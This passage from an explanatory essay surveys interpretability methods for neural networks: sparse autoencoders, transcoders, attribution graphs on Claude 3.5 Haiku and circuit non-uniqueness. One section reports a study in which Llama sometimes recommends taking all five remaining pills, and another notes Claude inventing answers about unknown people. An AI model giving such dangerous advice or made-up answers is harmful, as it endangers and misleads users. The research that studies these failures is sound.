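Bricken and colleagues give a less obvious case, a hypothetical model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model reads four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens for the other kinds. Its average loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training is meant to reduce, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens,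 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though one neuron cannot hold overlapping directions.

They reached this example after trying to prevent superposition during training. Even when they allowed only one neuron to fire at a time, individual neurons responded to several things. They concluded that changing the architecture would not produce a language model in which every neuron responds to only one thing. This is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's optimism about better architectures, though his retrained network classified images, and he does not claim that every neuron in a language model responds to only one thing.

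To show superposition in a trained model, then, researchers have to find more features than neurons and show that the model uses them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. Bricken and colleagues used one to rewrite the activations of their model's 512 neurons as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. If a is the list of neuron activations on one token, the autoencoder works in two steps:

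encoder: f = ReLU(W_e(a − b_d) + b_e)

decoder: â = W_d f + b_d

The encoder calculates how active each feature is, giving the list f. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, with a fixed length of 1. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds them up to get â, a copy of the original activations. The lists b_e and b_d are offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise:

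loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could give each neuron its own feature and copy every activation perfectly. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy.

In the example with three directions, suppose the second feature is active with a strength of 2, so that a is (−1, 1.73). An encoder that used the same three directions and no offsets would calculate −1, 2 and −1, and the ReLU would leave 0, 2 and 0. The decoder would then multiply the second direction by 2 and recover a exactly. The penalty would be 2λ. In practice, the autoencoder has to learn the directions from many examples. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion.

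A feature found this way has no name, so researchers label it in much the same way as a neuron. They read texts that activate it to different degrees and look at which tokens it makes more likely. They can also remove the feature, or hold it at a high value and see what the model writes. To label many features, Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude write and test the descriptions, much as OpenAI had done for neurons with GPT-4.

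Tests of a feature's effect on the output are especially informative, because the autoencoder is not trained on that output. When Claude used the descriptions to judge whether a feature or neuron promoted a given token, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The blind comparison with neurons

Bricken and colleagues also had a co-author rate features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater formed a hypothesis about each, then gave points for confidence in it, for how well it fitted the activations and the effects on the output, and for how specific it was. The median score was 0 out of 14 for neurons and 12 for features. They considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

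These ratings covered 162 features and neurons in total, from a model with only 512 neurons, and excluded the 460 of 4,096 features that were never or almost never active. The difference is still far too large to come from one rater's taste.

The test was stricter in one way than Cammarata's audits, whose 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations. The rater saw examples from the full range of activations and scored each part of the range separately, because many polysemantic neurons appear to respond to a single feature if one looks only at their strongest activations.

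*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports parallel work with the same method. According to Bricken and colleagues, that project, which used a six-layer model, also found that features were much easier to interpret than neurons.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but does not explain how the network computed them. Most of its features combine many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so explaining why a feature is active requires going back to the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this problem by training a substitute for the whole MLP layer.

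Their transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like those of an autoencoder, but it has a different target. It receives the MLP layer's input x and tries to produce the layer's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The transcoder is in effect a wider MLP layer in which few neurons are active at once. Like the original neurons, its units read from and write to the residual stream, so researchers can trace circuits by calculating from the weights how strongly one unit feeds into another.

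The weights can also help with labelling. Dunefsky and colleagues used them to calculate which tokens would directly activate one unit in GPT-2 small most strongly. The top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the unit detects Eastern European surnames.

They then compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing the source of each. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. The samples are too small to show that transcoders are better, but transcoders are more useful for tracing circuits and their features do not seem harder to interpret. However, the judges looked only at the strongest activations, a practice that Anthropic's rating was designed to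 avoid.

A transcoder also has a risk that neuron descriptions do not. It learns to produce the same outputs as the MLP layer, but it could compute them by different steps. Even a perfect explanation of the transcoder would then explain a different network that behaves similarly.

### Principal components in AlexNet

Researchers can also look for better directions without assuming superposition. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. These components are at right angles to each other, so there are never more of them than neurons.

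They measured completeness, or how well an explanation reflects what the network does, in two ways. One was the share of the variation in a layer's activations that a set of directions accounts for. In layer fc1, accounting for 80% of the variation took 42 principal components but 2,782 neurons. Principal components always do best on this measure, because no other set of 42 directions can account for more variation.

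The other measure was ablation, in which the researchers removed directions one after another, starting with those that varied most, and recorded how quickly AlexNet's accuracy fell. In most layers, removing principal components lowered accuracy more than removing neurons. This result was not guaranteed, since a direction can vary a lot without affecting the network's answer.

In a test of interpretability, 22 people saw two series of images for each direction. One series followed the direction from one end to the other, and the other contained the same images in random order. In every layer, people were on average better at picking the ordered series for principal components than for neurons. This shows that the images changed in a way people could see, but not that they could have said what the direction represented.

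These results are evidence that AlexNet spreads information over many neurons, but not evidence of superposition, because principal components do not overlap. Spreading is the easier problem to solve, since rotating the axes may be enough.

### Reconstruction errors and missing features

When Bricken and colleagues replaced their model's neuron activations with the autoencoder's copy, the model's predictions got worse, but only by 21% as much as when they set all the neurons to zero. The 4,096 features therefore recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. An autoencoder with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. The researchers expect that recovering the rest will take more and more features, because many features are probably rare.

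A good copy does not guarantee the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features, and added about 20 of them together to make each example. Some features appeared in about one example in 16, others in one in 300,000. They trained four popular kinds of autoencoder on this data, each with exactly 3,200 features.

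All four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. They almost always found the most common features and missed the rare ones, which contribute little to the average error. Even when every feature was equally common, one autoencoder found three of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9%. So the result depends heavily on the kind of autoencoder, and researchers can't use the reconstruction error to decide which result to trust. The exact percentages may not apply to language models, since real features are related to each other and these were independent.

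The rare features that an autoencoder misses could matter a lot. In *Circuits Updates – July 2024*, Olah discusses an autoencoder that found 13 million features in a version of Claude, including features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places. Olah infers that there are probably over a hundred times more features than the autoencoder found, and calls the missing ones the "dark matter" of neural networks. The estimate assumes that each fact has its own feature. If the model combines broader features to represent a coffee shop, far fewer may be missing.

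### Features that split and merge

Researchers can choose how many features to extract from a network, though its number of neurons is fixed. In Anthropic's one-layer model, an autoencoder with 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three. One responded mostly to letters, another to digits, and the third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 features, there were many more base64 features.

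Bricken and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model has clusters of closely related features, and a small autoencoder finds one average feature for each cluster while a larger one separates them. The third base64 feature supports this explanation, since it picked out a real distinction that nobody was looking for. Features also reappear across networks. When two models were trained from different random starting points, the median correlation between a feature in one model and its closest match in the other was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

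Features can merge as well as split, so a feature in a larger set may combine parts of several features in a smaller one. The larger sets are therefore not simply more detailed versions of the smaller ones. Bricken and colleagues accept that there may be no correct number of features. This weakens the claim that autoencoders find the network's own units, because if sets of different sizes are equally reasonable, no one set can be called the only real one.

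### Features in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The usual statistical analysis found activity related to the people's emotions because the researchers deliberately did not correct for making many comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem, since they also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

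Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They then had another language model describe the features. To score a description, a model judged whether the highlighted tokens in a text were really the ones that activated the feature. In many cases, especially with larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control test that kept the trained model's weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

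This is probably because language has the structure that autoencoders are designed to find. Each word is rare, and a random network still responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "nature" even if the network has learned nothing about nature. In 2023, Anthropic had found many such single-word features in the random network it used as a control, but could not make sense of the other features.

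Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, features in later layers stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The finding therefore shows that a high average score for descriptions is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned, but not that features in trained models are meaningless.

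Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, they gave each feature a random direction and kept it at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to that direction during training. In others, they fixed part of the autoencoder completely. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, these autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of whether changing features had the intended effect, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The version with limited movement still left room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. But if features need so little training to pass the standard tests, passing them cannot show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

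*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such results arise from a deeper problem: many different explanations can fit the same data equally well. It recommends comparing every explanation with one from a suitably randomised network. This criticism also applies to circuits and neurons, and descriptions of neurons would benefit from the same test. But neurons have the advantage of being part of the network even when their descriptions are wrong, while a feature may exist only in the autoencoder.

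### Dividing the weights instead

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this by dividing the network's weights, which do the computing, instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) applies the idea to the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, where the right answer is known. In the case with three features, W is a table with two rows and three columns, and the method should split it into three simpler tables that add up to W:

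| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part for feature 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Part for feature 2 | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0) |
| Part for feature 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.87) |

If only the second feature is active, the network needs only the second part, so removing the other two barely changes its output. One test of a good decomposition is therefore that each input should need few parts. Each part is a rank-1 matrix, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A neuron in an MLP layer also writes to one direction, but a part found this way need not correspond to a neuron.

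There would be more reason to think that such parts belong to the network than that autoencoder features do, since the parts add up to its actual weights. They could also explain both where the network stores a feature and what it does with it. But there are many ways to write a table of numbers as a sum of other tables, so researchers still need evidence that they have found the right one. They can check this in the toy network, where the answer is known, but not in a language model.

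### Millions of features and the charge of restatement

Critics who say that describing every neuron only restates the network could say the same about a list of features, which can be far longer. The MLP layer in Anthropic's one-layer model has 512 neurons and, not counting offsets, 131,072 weights. The autoencoder that recovered 94.5% of the layer's contribution has 131,072 features, as many as the layer has weights. Each feature has 512 encoder weights and 512 decoder weights, so the autoencoder has about 134 million weights.

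Supporters can reply that nobody needs the whole list at once. In the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, between 80 and 320 of 73,728 features were active on a typical token, depending on the setting. An explanation of the model's response to one token could leave out the rest. Researchers can also choose a shorter list, which they can't do with a fixed set of neurons. Bricken and colleagues suggest using a small set of features as a summary and a larger set to examine the details. If a model has memorised the coffee shops of San Francisco, any complete account of it will be long, whatever units the account uses.

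These replies make the list easier to use, but they do not explain how the features work together. Bricken and colleagues call the features a foothold, and say that turning many small findings into an understanding of the whole model would remain a fundamental obstacle even if autoencoders worked perfectly.

As with the neurons in the addition network, a shorter account would have to describe regularities across the features. One of Anthropic's larger autoencoders had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics. Researchers could treat these as one family, in which each feature combines a word with a context. If a hundred words each had a feature in a hundred contexts, a reader would need to learn only 200 items to understand all 10,000 features.

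That would work if the effect of "the" in a physics text equaled the effect of "the" plus the effect of physics. Bricken and colleagues suspect that it often doesn't. They think separate features let the model make sharper predictions than it could by adding two general effects. If so, the 200 items would be enough to name all 10,000 features, but not to predict exactly what each one does.

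## The view that explanation lies in how the parts are connected

Since a correct list of features or neurons doesn't explain how they work together, many researchers look for the explanation in the connections between them. *Zoom In* (2020) made the best-known case for this, proposing that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It called all three claims speculative and had only anecdotal evidence for the last. The companion article *Curve Detectors* argues that if all neurons were meaningful and their connections formed meaningful circuits, people could hope to reverse engineer a network completely.

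One neuron in Inception v1 responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. It is fed by two mirrored pathways that run through several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and the final neuron responds to either. The network could instead have detected dogs' heads by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The label "dog head" would fit both designs, but they could respond differently to a picture in which the snout is on the wrong side of the head.

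### Reading curve detection from the weights

The clearest example in *Zoom In* is a family of neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one angle, and together they cover all angles. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers.

Inception v1 applies each neuron at every position in an image, so the connection between an early curve detector and a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. If the early detector fires at a position with a positive weight, it excites the later one. When the two detectors respond most strongly to curves at the same angle, the positive weights lie along a curve at that angle, and the weights around them are negative or close to zero. The later detector therefore fires when the early one detects short pieces of curve at successive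 points along a longer curve.

In a simplified version, five weights along the curve would be 1 and the other twenty would be −0.2. If the early detector fired at all five positions on the curve, the later neuron would receive an input of 5. If it fired at two of those positions and three others, the input would be 1.4.

The real weights have more structure than this. Early detectors for the opposite angle inhibit the later neuron all along the curve. An early detector with a slightly different angle often has stronger weights towards the end of the curve where it fits better. A later detector for a different angle has the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

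*Zoom In* tested this account by setting all the weights by hand to match it, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) extended this work by rebuilding the network's curve-detection algorithm in a handmade network. Unlike ARC's handmade network, these curve detectors copy the trained neurons' mechanism, so they are evidence about how this particular network works. The account is still incomplete, because it leaves many smaller weights in the trained detectors unexplained.

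Understanding the weights also requires the right labels for the neurons. For example, Cammarata reinterpreted the car circuit when he changed his mind about what the supposed dog neurons detect, even though the weights were the same. Mixed neurons make the problem worse. *Zoom In* points out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

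### How researchers find circuits in language models

In a language model, a neuron can affect any later layer through the residual stream, and attention can carry its effect to later words. There are far too many possible connections to examine one by one, so researchers usually start from one output and look for the parts that contributed to it.

One way is activation patching, which Huang and colleagues used to test OpenAI's neuron descriptions. For example, researchers ask the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but replace one part's activation with the one it has when the question is about Oakland. If the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento, that part carries information about which city or state the question concerns. Ablation works similarly but needs no second prompt.

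Both methods test causes directly, but they need a separate run for every part. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe these methods in *circuit-tracer* and note that this takes a lot of computation even for small models. Testing every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B on a ten-token prompt would take about 4.6 million runs.

Gradient-based attribution is much cheaper. The gradient of an output score with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the score would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. One forward run and one backward calculation give the gradients for all neurons at once. The usual estimate of a neuron's contribution is:

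attribution = activation × gradient

Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient to estimate its effect assumes that the score changes at the same rate all the way down to an activation of zero. Suppose the score is ReLU(a − 2), where a is the neuron's activation, and a is 3. The score and the gradient are then both 1, so the attribution is 3. But switching the neuron off would lower the score only from 1 to 0. The estimate is three times the actual drop because the score stops falling once a drops below 2.

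The last step is pruning, in which researchers drop the parts and connections with the smallest effects. The threshold they choose determines how large the circuit is.

### How an attribution graph works

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this kind of error by analysing a modified model in which features do affect each other linearly. They replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one.

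Cross-layer transcoders make the circuits shorter. When the model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain in which every feature was about Copenhagen, because each layer mostly strengthened what the previous one had represented. The cross-layer transcoder represented the whole chain with features in the first layer.

The researchers then make two further changes, which apply only to the prompt they are studying. They hold attention fixed, so that each position takes information from the same earlier positions, in the same proportions, as in the original run. They do the same with the numbers that the model uses to rescale its vectors. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP layer. The modified model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, and the effect of one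 feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The total input to a feature is the sum of these effects. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and from a "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4. An error term contributes −0.2. The total input is 2 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 3, and without the "Texas" feature it would be 1.

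An attribution graph is a diagram of all these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand into what they call supernodes.

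### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Labelling the features is not enough to tell which, since a feature for Texas might be active even if it did not affect the answer.

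In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, leaves out the shortcut and describes the model as combining facts instead of repeating a memorised answer.

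Because the graph describes the modified model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. They set one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. When they did this to the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features made the "say a capital" features less active but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

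They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced Sacramento. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some required activating the substituted features more strongly.

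When the researchers inhibit a feature that contributes to several layers, they fix the outputs of those layers in advance. This guarantees that some of the effects within those layers match the graph, so changes in the model's answers are better evidence than changes in other features.

### Adding 36 and 59

A circuit can also explain why a part exists, which Marr thought finding a grandmother cell could not do. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit. The last-digit path includes what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This one activates features for sums ending in 5, which combine with the estimate to give 95.

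The network needs an intermediate step between the features for the two numbers and a feature for their sum, and the lookup-table features provide it. If a feature for "the sum is 5" received its input directly from the features for the two numbers, its total input would have the form g(x) + h(y), where g depends on one number and h on the other. To fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would need g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) to be positive. But these add up to the same total as g(1) + h(3) and g(2) + h(4), so at least one of those must be positive too, and the feature would wrongly fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

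Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled some of these features when they looked only at text examples. They thought the "6 and 9" feature detected sums ending in 5, because the text after it activated often contained such a sum. They corrected the label by plotting the feature's activation on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Few subjects besides arithmetic allow such a complete check.

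The circuit predicts the effects of interventions only approximately. When the researchers inhibited the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct first digit and the last digit of 9 plus 9. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for a last digit of 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91.

### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their reported discoveries cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic adds that it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

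One source of the problem is the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues trained it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a smaller 18-layer model:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active on an average token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

With the transcoder in place of its MLP layers and without the error terms, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or had a very high probability, so agreement on ordinary text could be higher. With the error terms, the outputs always match, but nobody can interpret what those terms contribute.

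Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on the error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt. In one example it was 0.61. The completeness score, which gives partial credit for tracing some of the inputs to important nodes, was 0.80. (Arora and colleagues use "completeness" for a different measure, which involves ablating a circuit.) Error terms can dominate the graph on an unusual prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph did not show how the model recognised the request as harmful.

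Holding attention fixed also leaves the attention pattern itself unexplained. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", a model can complete it by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word that followed. But the graph only contains a connection from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted one. It doesn't show why attention picked out "Sally", which is the step that needs explaining. Similarly, when Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter next to 1945 but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

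The graphs also contain only active features, although an inactive feature can matter. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. If Claude invents an answer about someone it doesn't know, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features were off. The researchers had to compare prompts about known and unknown people to find such features.

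Finally, the transcoder may reach the right result through steps that the original model does not use. In the Copenhagen example, Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder does not show this process. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reproduces the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same results, and common penalties for using many features favoured this replacement. Because the transcoder tends to leave out steps, this problem is unlikely to have created the Texas step in the Dallas graph, but it makes the direct connection from Dallas to Austin more doubtful.

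When the researchers changed features in both the original and the modified model, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore best treated as sources of hypotheses, as Ameisen and colleagues describe them.

### Grouping the parts automatically

The Dallas explanation depends heavily on the supernodes, which researchers chose and named by hand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the choosing and naming in *ADAG*. Their system works with any kind of part, but they applied it to the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

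For each neuron in a circuit, ADAG calculates how much each earlier token contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to the score of each likely next token. These contributions include influences that are easy to miss in the passages where a neuron fires. The researchers found that the previous eight tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

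The system then groups neurons whose lists are similar. On each prompt, it calculates a similarity for the inputs and another for the outputs, changes any negative value to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

combined similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.5, their combined similarity is 0.64. If the output similarity is −0.8, the combined similarity is zero, even though the same words activate both neurons. An ordinary average would give 0.05. The difference matters because neurons that respond to the same words often push the output in opposite directions, and a group containing both would have little overall effect.

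Language models then describe what drives each group and what it promotes, and the researchers score the descriptions by simulation. On eight groups that people had chosen for the Dallas prompt, values simulated from the automatic descriptions of inputs had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real values, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's descriptions. For descriptions of outputs, the averages were 0.81 for the language models and 0.65 for the expert. The language models had an advantage here because the system kept the best of 20 attempts.

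ADAG divided the neurons involved in a set of questions about state capitals into 64 groups. On the Dallas prompt, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first token of a capital's name made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect.

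Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that can lead Llama to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about the assistant's earlier "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left, cannot remember which to take next and is in a hurry. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. The researchers collected 50 answers with each of several groups switched off, and 50 more with its activations doubled. Without any change, 28% of answers were harmful:

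| Automatic label | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The "pills safety redirect" group does what its label suggests, although 21% of the answers without it were also incoherent. The last two labels suggest the opposite of what happened. The model became less dangerous without "medication safety deflection" and more dangerous without "unsafe pill advice framing". So the grouping found neurons that matter for this behaviour, but the descriptions did not reliably predict what changing those neurons would do.

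### From one prompt to a general mechanism

Researchers at several organisations have reproduced many of Anthropic's results on smaller models. In a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, they call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can explain how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. This is close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's objection to listing every step of a computation, although a pruned graph is much shorter than a full trace.

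Attribution graphs can miss structure in a model's computation, and the review gives addition as an example. Other researchers found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition don't contain this structure. They have separate lookup-table features for different combinations of digits. These features may reproduce the right answer on each prompt but break up a pattern that covers all the prompts.

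Combining graphs from many prompts is difficult because different features can do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The exact features in a circuit found on one of these prompts may therefore not be involved in the others.

Another option is to study the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. The difficulty is interference. Because millions of features share the residual stream, two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more importance to connections between features that are often active together, but this hides cases in which one feature consistently keeps another inactive. The approach worked best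 for addition, where they could limit the analysis to features active on sums. For example, they found that features promoting numbers ending in 5 receive input from lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

### Many circuits in one small network

Even for a single behaviour, there may be more than one circuit that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two inputs, A and B, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this with simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for each of the two acceptable cases separately:

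| A | B | A or B | Not both | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers first looked for circuits by testing every possible part of the network with everything else removed. They found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical step, consistent with its activations and with the interpretations of the neurons before it. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

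A neuron can have several interpretations because its activation is a number, while a logical step has only two values. If a neuron adds two inputs, A and B, which are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. Someone who counts 1 and 2 as "on" will conclude that it computes "A or B", and someone who counts only 2 will conclude that it computes "A and B". Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from insisting on logical steps, and describing the neuron as "A plus B" would avoid it in this case.

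Méloux and colleagues then started with the two algorithms in the table and searched the network for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they set those neurons to the state they would have if the step had a different value, and checked that the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so by this standard the same network uses both.

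As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. But training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so their parts may be less interchangeable, but no one can check this by listing all the circuits in such a model.

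### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be the only one, as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

This reply works better for some of their results than for others. The 159 arrangements all passed tests in which the researchers changed the network and predicted the outcome. The 85 circuits only had to work with the rest of the network removed, which shows that each is sufficient for XOR but not that the full network relies on it. If two circuits share no hidden neurons, someone who thinks the network relies on the first would expect it to fail without that circuit, but the second might still produce the right answer.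 Explanations based on different circuits therefore lead to different predictions, and further experiments could rule some of them out. One such experiment would be to remove a circuit and keep the rest, as Arora and colleagues do to measure completeness.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards of this kind, under which an explanation must also justify what it leaves out. They doubt that preferring simple circuits would be enough, since rejecting a completely different explanation because it has one more node seems arbitrary. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also accept that a unique explanation may not exist.

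How much this matters depends on the researcher's goal. The Sacramento experiment is good evidence that Claude's answer passes through a representation of the state, even if several different sets of features could represent Texas. But a researcher trying to stop the model from naming the capital would need to find every route to the answer, including any shortcut from Dallas.

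## The view that explanation belongs above the level of parts

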